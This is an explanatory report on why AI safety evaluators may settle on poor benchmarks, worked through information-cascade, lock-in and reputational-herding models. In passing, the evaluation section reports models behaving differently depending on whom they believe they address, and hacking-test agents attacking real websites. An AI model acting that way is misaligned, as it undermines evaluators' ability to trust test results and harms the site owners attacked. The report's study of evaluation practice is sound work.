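# Information cascades and the adoption of poor AI safety tests

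## Who tests AI models, and what they see of one another's work

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do and whether it might cause harm. The companies that build the models do this, as do governments, non-profit groups and universities. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outsider for a yearly audit. In this report, an evaluator is anyone who chooses a test for a model or issues a verdict on a model. Evaluators can usually read which tests earlier evaluators ran, and the scores, before deciding what to run themselves. This is mostly helpful, but it could also spread mistakes. If each new evaluator takes earlier choices as evidence that a test is good, many could end up relying on a test that hardly any of them checked.

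### From one question to a system card

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models. A hypothetical benchmark could test whether a model will help a user poison an animal. In one task, the user might complain about a neighbour's barking dog and ask which household product would make it ill without a vet noticing. The model passes if it declines to name a product. The benchmark might contain 400 such requests, and a model's score would be the share it declines.

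In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the thing somebody wants to know about. In the invented case, the task is to answer the 400 requests and the metric is the share declined. The phenomenon is something like willingness to help with cruelty to animals, which nobody can observe directly.

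A safety evaluation is any test of whether a model can or will cause harm. Benchmarks are one form of it. A guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice* (2026), lists several others: red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points; uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with, say, an internet search; and propensity evaluations, which look at how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. (Usage varies. The guide itself writes "evaluation" where many people would write "benchmark".)

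Developers publish the tests they ran on a model, and the results, in a document called a system card or model card, so others can see which tests each developer uses. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Outside research, companies use results from static benchmarks in marketing and in deciding whether to release a model, and the same results appear in procurement guidelines and policy debates, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025).

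### The evaluators of late 2026

The laboratories that build AI models also test them, and of all evaluators they have the most to gain from a good result. Outside auditors include METR, a non-profit that rates models on tasks people have also done, scoring each task's difficulty by how long it took those people. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, another non-profit, reported in August 2026 that models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to.

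Public institutes also test AI models. The International Network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conversation with Lawfare, Christina Knight described an AI safety institute as a government-backed scientific office, and said that of ten such offices worldwide, only the EU's is a regulator. The others can publish a method and hope that people adopt it. The US office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST asked for comments on its draft guide to benchmark testing, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

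Academic groups build many of the benchmarks and also criticise them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for instance, answers NIST's request with its researchers' own findings on how reliably AI agents perform. All these groups overlap, which gives people in the field many chances to learn which tests their colleagues run. *Measuring what Matters* has contributors from Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, and Akhtar and colleagues disclose that some members of their coalition had contributed to models or evaluations in the study.

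Lawmakers have lately begun to want more than advice from outside evaluators, and events in 2026 gave them reasons. AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). In July, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes an older argument, that a company assessing its own work has a conflict of interest, and adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise.

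In July 2026, Illinois enacted an AI safety law that requires audits from January 2028. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In September, California passed two laws, one on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a registry of evaluators. A bill in the US Congress would require independent audits nationwide (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois and California measures (MLex, 2026).

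None of this settles which tests an auditor should use. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that audits under the Illinois law confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". Levi and colleagues add that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. But Krywko found that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. An auditor who must follow best practices that the field has not agreed on will probably look at what other auditors do.

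### Copying a test and copying a verdict

An evaluator can copy a test or a verdict from a predecessor, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a laboratory might run the barking-dog benchmark on its own model and report that the model declined 97% of the requests. If a public institute then uses the same benchmark to examine a different model, it copies the test, but it still has to put the 400 requests to that model and gets its own results. An auditor examining the laboratory's model copies the verdict if they conclude from the 97% figure that the model is safe in this respect, without running any tests.

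Mistakes spread differently when an organisation copies another's test than when it copies another's verdict on a model. Flaws in a copied test affect the results for every model it is run on, although each new run also gives somebody a chance to read the answers and notice a problem. A mistaken verdict affects only one model, but copying it adds no new observations, so two organisations vouch for the model on one organisation's evidence. Anyone who can read a test's items can look for faults in it, but an evaluator needs access to the model to check a verdict, and before release only the developer can grant that.

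The International Network's guide touches on both kinds of copying, and its readers include people setting up as auditors for the first time. It covers only existing evaluations. It recommends that most evaluators start by surveying public benchmarks. They should then judge whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, using what they can find out about its "construction, validation, and usage by others", and consider whether others have already reported results on it. The guide therefore treats other people's choices as evidence about which test to use.

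The guide recommends that evaluators make sure early results broadly agree with the developer's scores or other published evaluations, and investigate large discrepancies. This is sound advice because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model, and comparing scores is an easy way to catch that. But it also means that an evaluator whose result differs from everyone else's starts by suspecting a fault in the set-up.

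The guide also recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible. An evaluator who follows the guide therefore has some evidence of its own about a test and some from what others chose. It is difficult to decide how much weight to give each.

Writing a new test would avoid the difficulty, but good tests are hard to make, and AI has not made it easy so far. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, a small auditor has good reason to use an existing test.

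### Poor tests and saturated tests

A poor test has lower validity, more faulty items or less reliable scoring than an alternative that evaluators could use. If nothing better exists, an evaluator who uses a flawed test and reports its limits has made no mistake.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A model that refused every request mentioning an animal would score 100% on the barking-dog benchmark, but it would also refuse to tell an owner whether grapes are bad for dogs. Its perfect score would therefore be almost no evidence of its attitude to cruelty. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes a mistake people make in practice. They see a model solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems and conclude that it reasons like an expert mathematician, though expert reasoning takes much more than those problems test.

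Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles presenting benchmarks for language models, and 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of validity. Validity seems especially hard to show in safety, because benchmarks for alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people want) often try to measure concepts such as "harmlessness" that have no agreed definition. The articles come from research conferences up to 2024, so they are a poor guide to the private tests that laboratories run now, but they do cover the kind of public benchmark that an evaluator would find in a survey.

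A benchmark can also contain faulty items. For example, one of the 400 requests might come from a new owner asking which cleaning products to keep away from a puppy, but be misfiled as harmful. A model that gives a helpful answer would then lose a point. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied closely. Their category includes wrong answers and ambiguous questions, but also demographic imbalance and test questions that had leaked into training data, so at most 40 of the benchmarks had documented faults in the items themselves.

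Scoring is unreliable when the same answer can earn different marks. Evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader, and it might pass a reply on one run and fail it on the next, particularly if the reply refuses the request and then adds general safety advice. The International Network wants evaluators to check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of replies. Readers also need to know how much of the gap between two models' scores is noise, but only 16% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

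Saturation is something else, although complaints about benchmarks often mix the two. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score alike, close to the highest score that any model reaches, so that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar and colleagues turn the "alike" part into a number. Take the scores of the best model and the fifth best, *s*₁ and *s*₅, as fractions between 0 and 1, and divide the gap between them by an estimate of its random error:

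$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of items, and the index *S* approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. If the best model declines 96% of the 400 barking-dog requests and the fifth best declines 94%, then *R* is about 0.29 and *S* is about 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. With scores of 90% and 70%, *S* drops to about 0.07.

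By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, but the exact count should be treated with some caution because it depends on the formula. The formula uses the square root of *n* instead of the standard *n* to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. With plain *n*, the index in the 96-and-94 example falls from 0.92 to 0.18. When the authors tested that switch, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models bunched at 40% would look just as saturated, a condition the authors call stagnation.

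A saturated test can be a good one. If the barking-dog items are sound and every leading model declines 99% of them, that is good news, and evaluators can move on to something harder. A poor test may rank models by something irrelevant, yet look more useful than the saturated test because it spreads their scores out. Anyone can see saturation in the published scores, but a mislabelled item or a weak link between score and phenomenon stays hidden until someone checks for it. An evaluator who chooses tests by watching others can therefore avoid a saturated test much more easily than a poor one.

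People can also knowingly stay with a poor test. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The Markup for *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that many benchmarks are of low quality, but that a popular one is hard to leave because people want to compare new models with old ones. In what economists call an information cascade, each evaluator would instead prefer to use the better test and have some evidence about which one that is, but the others' choices would make it sensible to choose the same test regardless of that evidence. Could evaluators who each act sensibly settle on a poor test because they learn from one another's choices?

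## The information-cascade model, worked through for the choice of a test

In theory, two evaluators could be enough to start a cascade towards a poor test. Three economics papers showed how such cascades form. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named the idea and gave its simplest model. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same result with a different model. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, applied the idea to investors who buy shares in a new offering one after another.

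### The assumptions

Suppose that a line of evaluators must each decide whether to adopt the barking-dog benchmark or keep an older test of the same thing. The binary model then assumes the following:

1. The benchmark is either better than the older test or worse, and at the start both are equally likely.
2. Each evaluator either adopts the benchmark or rejects it. Nobody can run both tests or put off the decision.
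3. Each evaluator has one private signal from its own checks, which is either favourable or unfavourable to the benchmark. The signal is correct with probability *p*, which is above one half and the same for everybody. Given the truth, the signals are independent, so one evaluator's mistake makes nobody else's more likely.
4. The evaluators choose one at a time, in an order that none of them controls. Each sees all the earlier choices. It does not see the signals behind them, or how well the choices turned out.
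5. An evaluator gains 1 if it picks the better test and 0 if it picks the worse one. It gains nothing from using the same test as others, which rules out coordination benefits.
6. An evaluator that finds the two tests equally likely to be the better one follows its own signal.
7. Everyone knows all of this, including the value of *p*, and knows that everyone else reasons correctly.

In the original paper, an undecided person tosses a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research since then, uses the rule in point 6 instead, which makes the arithmetic simpler. Point 7 matters because evaluators can only work out what their predecessors knew if they understand how their predecessors decided.

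Several of these assumptions don't hold for real evaluators, who can run two tests if they have the time. The model is still useful because it leaves out the usual explanations for bad group decisions. Nobody in it is careless or afraid of standing out, and everybody wants to find the better test.

For example, if *p* is 0.7 and the benchmark is the worse test, about seven in ten evaluators who read through some of its items will form a bad impression of it, and about three in ten will form a good one.

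### The first three evaluators

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use here in the form of odds. The odds that the benchmark is the better test start at 1 to 1. Each favourable signal multiplies them by *p*/(1−*p*), which is 7/3 when *p* is 0.7, and each unfavourable signal divides them by the same number. After *f* favourable and *u* unfavourable signals,

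$$\text{odds}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{f-u}$$

so only the difference between the two counts matters.

The first evaluator has only its own signal to go on and follows it, so everyone else can infer the signal from its choice.

Suppose the first evaluator adopted the benchmark. If the second also has a favourable signal, the odds are 49 to 9 in the benchmark's favour and it adopts too. If its signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out, and by the rule for ties it follows its own signal and rejects the benchmark. Its choice therefore reveals its signal, just as the first evaluator's did.

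If the first two evaluators disagreed, their signals cancel, and the third evaluator is in the same position as the first was. If both adopted and the third evaluator's own checks turned out badly, it knows of two favourable signals and one unfavourable. The odds are then 7 to 3, or a 70% chance that the benchmark is the better test, so it should adopt. With a favourable signal the odds would have been almost 13 to 1 and it would also have adopted, so its own checks no longer affect its decision.

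The fourth evaluator can work out that the third would have adopted the new test whatever its own signal, so it learns nothing from the third's choice. It knows of the same two favourable signals, plus its own, so it adopts the test too, as does every later evaluator. If the first two evaluators both reject the new test, the same reasoning leads everyone after them to keep the older one.

A cascade can form without anyone making a mistake. The third evaluator is right to adopt the test given the information it has, and it would choose the worse test more often if it followed its own signal. But later evaluators lose, because they would have learned something if the third had acted on its own signal. Banerjee calls this loss a "herd externality", a harm to others that the person deciding has no reason to consider.

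The same reasoning applies to verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper. Since referees cannot judge quality perfectly, the news should count against the paper. If the second journal also rejects it, a referee at a third journal has even more reason to reject it.

### Hidden and visible signals

A cascade can block learning because evaluators see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. Suppose the barking-dog benchmark is the worse test, and the first two evaluators receive favourable signals about it while the next three receive unfavourable ones. If the signals stay private, all five evaluators adopt the benchmark, and so does everyone after them.

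Now suppose that each evaluator publishes its findings. The third still adopts, because the count is two to one in favour. The fourth faces a tie, follows its own signal and rejects. The fifth sees three unfavourable findings against two favourable ones and rejects as well. As more evaluators publish, unfavourable findings will outnumber favourable ones by about seven to three, and the field will settle on the older test.

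The third evaluator overrides its own signal in both versions. When findings are public, though, the fourth evaluator can see the third's bad result and use it. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that the two versions produce identical choices until a cascade starts. After that, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes people's behaviour only if they can see it.

When the signals are hidden, their order also matters. If the three unfavourable signals come first in the example, the first two evaluators reject the test and so everyone after them does too, even though the evidence is the same.

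### How often the whole line is wrong

A cascade starts when two evaluators in a pair receive the same signal. Both signals are correct with probability *p*², and both are mistaken with probability (1−*p*)², so the chance that a pair starts a cascade is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

With *p* at 0.7, the first two evaluators' signals agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%, and a cascade begins. The pair splits the other 42% of the time, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the next two evaluators start again. The chance that five pairs in a row split is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%. On average, only 3.4 evaluators act on their own evidence before a cascade begins. Even when signals are barely better than a coin toss, Bikhchandani and colleagues put the average at just under four.

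The cascade is wrong if the pair that started it had two mistaken signals. Since every split pair takes the line back to the beginning, it makes no difference which pair that is:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

At *p* = 0.7, this is 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. At *p* = 0.6 it is 0.16/0.52, or about 31%.

The evaluators could do far better by pooling their signals. If 21 of them reported their signals privately, the majority would be right about 97% of the time at *p* = 0.7. In a cascade, the same evaluators would be right about 84.5% of the time, roughly as often as a majority vote of just five.

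| Reliability of each signal (*p*) | Wrong cascade, ties follow own signal | Wrong cascade, ties by coin toss | Majority of 21 pooled signals wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30.8% | 36.8% | 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 15.5% | 24.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 14.3% | 0.1% |

The coin-toss column comes from the formula for the original 1992 model. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, derive it step by step. Wrong cascades are more common in this column because the second evaluator may have adopted on a coin toss despite an unfavourable signal. The third evaluator knows this could have happened, but two adoptions still outweigh its own signal. A small change in the rule for ties raises the error rate at *p* = 0.7 by more than half, so 15.5% can't be read as an estimate of how often real evaluators choose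 badly.

An evaluator that joins a cascade is still right more often than one that ignores everybody else, 84.5% of the time compared with 70%. The improvement is smaller when signals are poor. At *p* = 0.6, accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, and as *p* approaches one half the improvement disappears.

Banerjee opens with an example in which a single person starts the cascade. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and everyone initially thinks A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people have a signal favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first, leaving only the initial 51% in favour of A, so they go to A too. All hundred end up at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If evaluators began with a slight preference for a well-known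 benchmark, one adoption would be enough to start a cascade.

In Banerjee's full model, people choose from a range of options, only one of which is right, and some people have no information. People still herd, and Banerjee shows that a large enough group would do better if the first few could not see one another's choices. Welch found something similar for share offerings. They succeed or fail quickly because later investors copy earlier ones, and an underwriter may want to sell in separate markets so that investors communicate less.

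### What five adoptions prove

Suppose an auditor finds that five organisations have adopted the same public benchmark. If all five decided independently, each adoption reveals a favourable signal, and the odds that the benchmark is the better test are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If they chose in sequence and the first two started a cascade, only those two adoptions reveal signals, and the odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1.

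The gap widens as the number of adopters grows. Twenty independent adoptions would give odds of more than 20 million to 1. In a cascade that began with two adoptions, the odds are still 5.4 to 1 after twenty adoptions or two thousand.

An auditor may not know whether the five organisations worked independently or in sequence. If it thinks beforehand that the two were equally likely, the odds that the benchmark is good are about 7 to 1, much closer to the 5.4 to 1 for organisations working in sequence than to the 69 to 1 for independent ones. Five independent evaluators will all adopt a good benchmark only 17% of the time, because at least one of them will probably have a misleading signal, while evaluators who can see earlier choices will all adopt it 49% of the time. Unanimity therefore raises the probability of copying, in this example from 50% to 77%.

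The same principle holds when a few evaluators reject the test early on. If six evaluators adopt, reject, adopt, adopt, adopt and adopt, the first two choices cancel, the next two start a cascade and the last two add no information. The odds are still 5.4 to 1, although five adoptions against one rejection look like stronger evidence. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), which studies people who rank options by comparing them in pairs, describes the same effect. After a cascade starts, the record of choices keeps growing but the number of informative choices does not.

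This result depends on evaluators seeing the whole sequence. *Informative Imitation* (2026) models people who see only a limited number of predecessors and cannot tell how long a herd has lasted. In that model, a herd can become more informative when people with no evidence of their own are more likely to join it. An evaluator that has seen only the last few system cards may be closer to that situation than to the binary model.

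### How one published check can break a cascade

A cascade that has passed through 200 evaluators is as easy to upset as one that has passed through three, because both rest on the same two signals. Suppose somebody publishes an unfavourable check of the benchmark that is as reliable as one evaluator's private signal. The odds in favour of the benchmark drop from 49:9 to 7:3. If the next evaluator's own signal is also unfavourable, the odds become even, so it goes by that signal and rejects the benchmark. If its signal is favourable, it adopts the benchmark. Its choice again depends on its own signal, so later evaluators can learn from that choice.

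Publishing one check will not always correct a wrong cascade. Suppose the benchmark is the worse test and everyone is adopting it. There is a 70% chance that the published check is unfavourable, and then a 70% chance that the next evaluator's signal is too, so the line returns to even odds 49% of the time. From there it has the usual 84.5% chance of settling on the better test, which gives the check about a 41% chance of correcting the cascade. If the line is already on the better test, the same check has about a 1.4% chance of moving it to the worse one for good. Publishing one check after a cascade has started therefore cuts the risk of ending on the wrong test from 15.5% to about 10%.

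The risk keeps falling as more evidence is published. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated this effect for a line of a thousand people, with *p* at 0.75 and ties broken by coin toss. With no public signals, the line was in the correct cascade by the thousandth person 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raised this to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%.

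How reliable a published check must be to break a cascade depends on what undecided evaluators do. If they follow their own signals, the check must be at least as reliable as a private signal, because the next evaluator will adopt the test despite a weaker check. If they toss a coin, a weaker check is enough, because the cascade may rest on one favourable signal and a toss that happened to favour adoption. With *p* at 0.7, a check that is right only about 57% of the time could then break the cascade.

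Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real cascade among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. None of them planted a new hybrid seed in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much corn, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The example fits the model loosely at best, because the villagers had eaten the corn before they gave it up, whereas nobody in the basic model learns from results.

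People who ignore others' choices can also break a cascade. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, added some people to the model who always follow their own signal, and assumed that nobody else can tell who they are. Wrong cascades eventually die out if enough such people keep appearing, and the share needed shrinks as the line gets longer. The best probability of acting on one's own signal alone at position *t* is a constant divided by *t*. For *p* = 0.7, their formula gives a constant of about 24, so roughly the first two dozen people would all have to ignore each other. The formula applies to very long lines and would be of little use to a field with only a few dozen evaluators.

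Fragility is one of the few things that might distinguish a cascade from other kinds of conformity. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people conform because of sanctions or because they benefit from using what others use, each new adopter makes the pattern harder to break. Once a cascade has started, further adopters don't have this effect. If evaluators kept using a test after several good published checks had counted against it, the binary model would explain their behavior poorly.

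### Cascades and herds

A herd is a run of identical choices, whatever the cause. An evaluator is in a cascade only if its choice would still have been its best option if its own checks had given the opposite result.

A herd can form without a cascade. Five evaluators who have never heard of each other might all adopt a good benchmark because all five had favourable signals. Even when there is a cascade, the two evaluators who start it are part of the herd but not the cascade, since each acted on its own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe models in which some signals are strong enough to outweigh any history of earlier choices. In those models everyone eventually makes the same correct choice, but no cascade ever occurs.

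A cascade can also occur without much of a herd. One evaluator may ignore its own signal and copy the two before it, but the next evaluator may be better informed and choose differently.

Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had participants report their beliefs as well as make choices, because cascades and herds can look exactly alike from outside. Nobody has a record like that for AI evaluators. A count of the benchmarks in developers' model cards, such as the one by Akhtar and colleagues, can reveal a herd. Identifying a cascade would also require knowing what each developer thought of a test before running it, and whether it would have chosen differently had it held the opposite opinion.

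## Other reasons why evaluators settle on the same test

Evaluators could all keep using a test they know is poor. A cascade requires evaluators to be unsure how good the test is, because each copies the others only for what their choices might reveal about it. Several other causes of convergence don't depend on this uncertainty, and some would persist even after someone published a flaw that ought to end a cascade.

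### The value of a matching score

A coordination benefit is what an evaluator gains from using the same test as others, whether or not the test is good. Mainly, readers can compare the evaluator's scores with everyone else's.

Suppose every evaluator uses the barking-dog benchmark and knows that a newer test is better. Running the newer test is worth 1 to an evaluator, running the barking-dog benchmark is worth 0.6, and using the same test as everyone else adds 0.5. An evaluator that keeps the benchmark gets 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and one that switches alone gets 1, so nobody switches. If they all switched together, each would get 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

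Publishing the benchmark's flaws does nothing here, because the evaluators already know about them. News of a further flaw might help, but only if it lowers the benchmark's worth from 0.6 to below 0.5, the point at which an evaluator does better by switching alone. If the worth falls only to 0.55, an evaluator who keeps using the benchmark still gets 1.05.

The first evaluators to switch to a newer test lose by it, even though their switching makes it worthwhile for the rest to follow. Suppose there are 21 evaluators, and each gets the 0.5 multiplied by the share of the other 20 who use the same test. The first to switch drops from 1.1 to 1. When two more have joined it, each of the three gets 1.05, still less than they had at the start. A fourth evaluator would get 1.075 from the newer test and 1.025 from the old one, so from then on the rest gain by following. Farrell and Saloner (1986),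 in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, called this reluctance to switch "excess inertia". They also described the opposite danger, "excess momentum", since a move to a new standard strands the people who stay on the old one.

Unlike many users of a technology, evaluators can avoid being locked in by running both tests. An evaluator that publishes the old score for comparison and relies on the new one for its own judgement gets 1.5 minus the cost of the extra run, which is more than 1.1 if the extra run costs less than 0.4. Coordination benefits should therefore lock evaluators in less firmly than they do railways with different track gauges. But the old scores would still be published, and somebody may rely on them.

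*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) suggests how a group could come to share a poor test. It models people who choose between two technologies that both become more valuable as more people adopt them. Half the people naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. They arrive in random order, and each knows exactly what both technologies are currently worth to them.

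Suppose the technologies are two tests, each evaluator prefers one of them by 0.4, and every earlier user adds 0.1 to a test's worth. While the tests have similar numbers of users, everyone picks their own favourite, and the lead changes at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Once one test is five users ahead, its lead is worth 0.5. This outweighs the 0.4, so even evaluators who prefer the other test choose the leader, and the lead can only grow. On average, a test gets five users ahead after 25 choices, and which test does so depends only on the order in which evaluators arrive.

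As in a cascade, a few early choices determine the outcome, but the adopters in Arthur's model don't lack information, and each new one makes the outcome harder to reverse. Small incentives don't help. In the example with the newer test, paying each evaluator 0.05 to switch would change nothing, while paying anything above 0.1 would make them all switch. Arthur warned governments that they face this "razor-edge" when they subsidise a technology that has fallen behind.

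Under his model, an early lead could also turn a mediocre test into a good one. Technologies often improve because people use them, and a test might too if its users report faulty items and somebody corrects them.

### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The evidence that the QWERTY keyboard was a bad standard is weak, although it is economists' favourite example of a bad lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, made this worse because manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply but trained typists could not easily relearn one. The industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, just as better machines were removing its original purpose, which was to stop typebars from jamming.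 David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system".

To show that a better system existed, he pointed to the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that typists retrained on it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. Their popular account in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the long search it took to find a copy of the Navy study. In that study, 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak machines, a gain of 75%, while another 18, given further training on QWERTY, gained only 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of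 its first four tests to the average of its last four. The QWERTY typists had already improved during those first four tests, so starting from their average cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, conducted the Navy experiment himself, according to a professor who later ran a keyboard trial for the US government.

Liebowitz and Margolis suspected that the modern writers who cited the Navy study had never read it and had relied on other people's accounts. If so, the best-known case of lock-in is famous partly because people copied a verdict without checking it. A bad study doesn't prove that the two layouts are equally good, and Liebowitz and Margolis were openly defending markets against their critics. But Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also judged QWERTY and its foreign variants efficient for the people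 who used them.

Liebowitz and Margolis make a more general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), and it matters more for AI tests. They count a lock-in as a market failure only if somebody knew of a better option and had a feasible way of reaching it. They applied this to a payoff table from the published version of Arthur's model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the table, the first adopter receives 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B is better if enough people adopt it. On one reading of the table, B pulls ahead after 30 adoptions. Adopters who knew this and expected many others to adopt would choose B from the start. If nobody could have known it, choosing A was bad luck and not an avoidable error.

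An owner of B could also pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that, with 100 expected adopters, B's owner could afford up to 2,090 in such payments, and A's owner only 1,450.

That remedy works poorly for a free public benchmark because nobody collects the later gains, so somebody else, perhaps a body such as the International Network, would have to organise the move. In the example where everyone gets 1.1 and could get 1.5, the move is worth organising if that costs less than 0.4 per evaluator. If it costs more, evaluators can do no better than stay with the poor test. To answer this objection, anyone who claims that evaluators are stuck with a bad test would need to show that a better one exists, that evaluators know this, and that moving to it would cost less than the gain.

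### Safety in numbers

Reputational herding means copying others because being wrong alone damages one's reputation more than being wrong together. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may ignore what they know and imitate other managers' investments to protect their standing in the job market. An auditor that hopes to win its next client could have the same motive.

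A numerical version shows how strong that motive can be. Suppose half of all auditors are competent, and no auditor knows whether it is one of them. Competent auditors all notice the same evidence about a test, and that evidence is right 80% of the time. The others might as well toss a coin. A first auditor has adopted a test that was equally likely to be good or bad, and a second auditor's own checks have turned out badly. Clients take each choice as a sincere report of what the auditor found, and later learn whether the test was any good. Bayes' rule then gives the probability they assign to the second auditor's being competent:

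| Second auditor's choice | It turns out right | It turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first auditor | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first auditor | 53% | 13% |

Two competent auditors would never disagree, so disagreement looks bad even for the auditor who turns out to be right. The two auditors' evidence cancels out, so either choice has an even chance of being correct. The second auditor therefore copies the first, because copying gives it an expected rating of about 56%, compared with 33% for dissent.

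The auditor would keep copying despite quite strong contrary evidence. With these numbers, it benefits from dissenting only when it thinks the test has less than a 12% chance of being good. An auditor that cared only about choosing the better test would switch once that chance fell below 50%. Concern for reputation can therefore keep a test in use after a published check that would have broken a cascade, although a damning enough check would still end its use.

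Scharfstein and Stein believed that this kind of herding required competent people to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their paper, showed that this is true only in a special case. If competent auditors' mistakes were independent in the example, being wrong in company would be no better than being wrong alone, and the second auditor would have no preference between copying and dissenting. But this holds only if the test started at exactly even odds. If the auditors began with a slight preference for it, perhaps because it was famous, the second auditor would copy, because choosing the famous test would be more likely to make it look right.

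In that version, reputational herding and a cascade can lead to identical choices, so an outside observer could not tell whether an auditor was trying to be right or to protect their reputation.

### Rules, flattering scores and honest agreement

Sometimes a law, a contract or a large customer requires a particular test, and evaluators run it even if they all think it poor. Other rules leave the choice of test open. Branford and Kraft (2026) note in *The Benchmark Trap* that the EU's AI Act requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Somebody still has to choose the tests for those qualities. Evaluators can also acquire a test as part of a package. Branford and Kraft mention RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic output that is included in larger collections of tests. An evaluator that runs the whole collection runs RealToxicityPrompts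 too, perhaps without having an opinion about it.

Developers may also choose tests that make their models look good. When they are testing ability, this should usually lead them to choose different tests, because a ranking that one developer would like to advertise makes its rivals look worse. But every developer can pass the same easy safety test. If all the leading models declined 99% of the barking-dog requests, their developers could all report a good result, and none would have much reason to look for a harder test.

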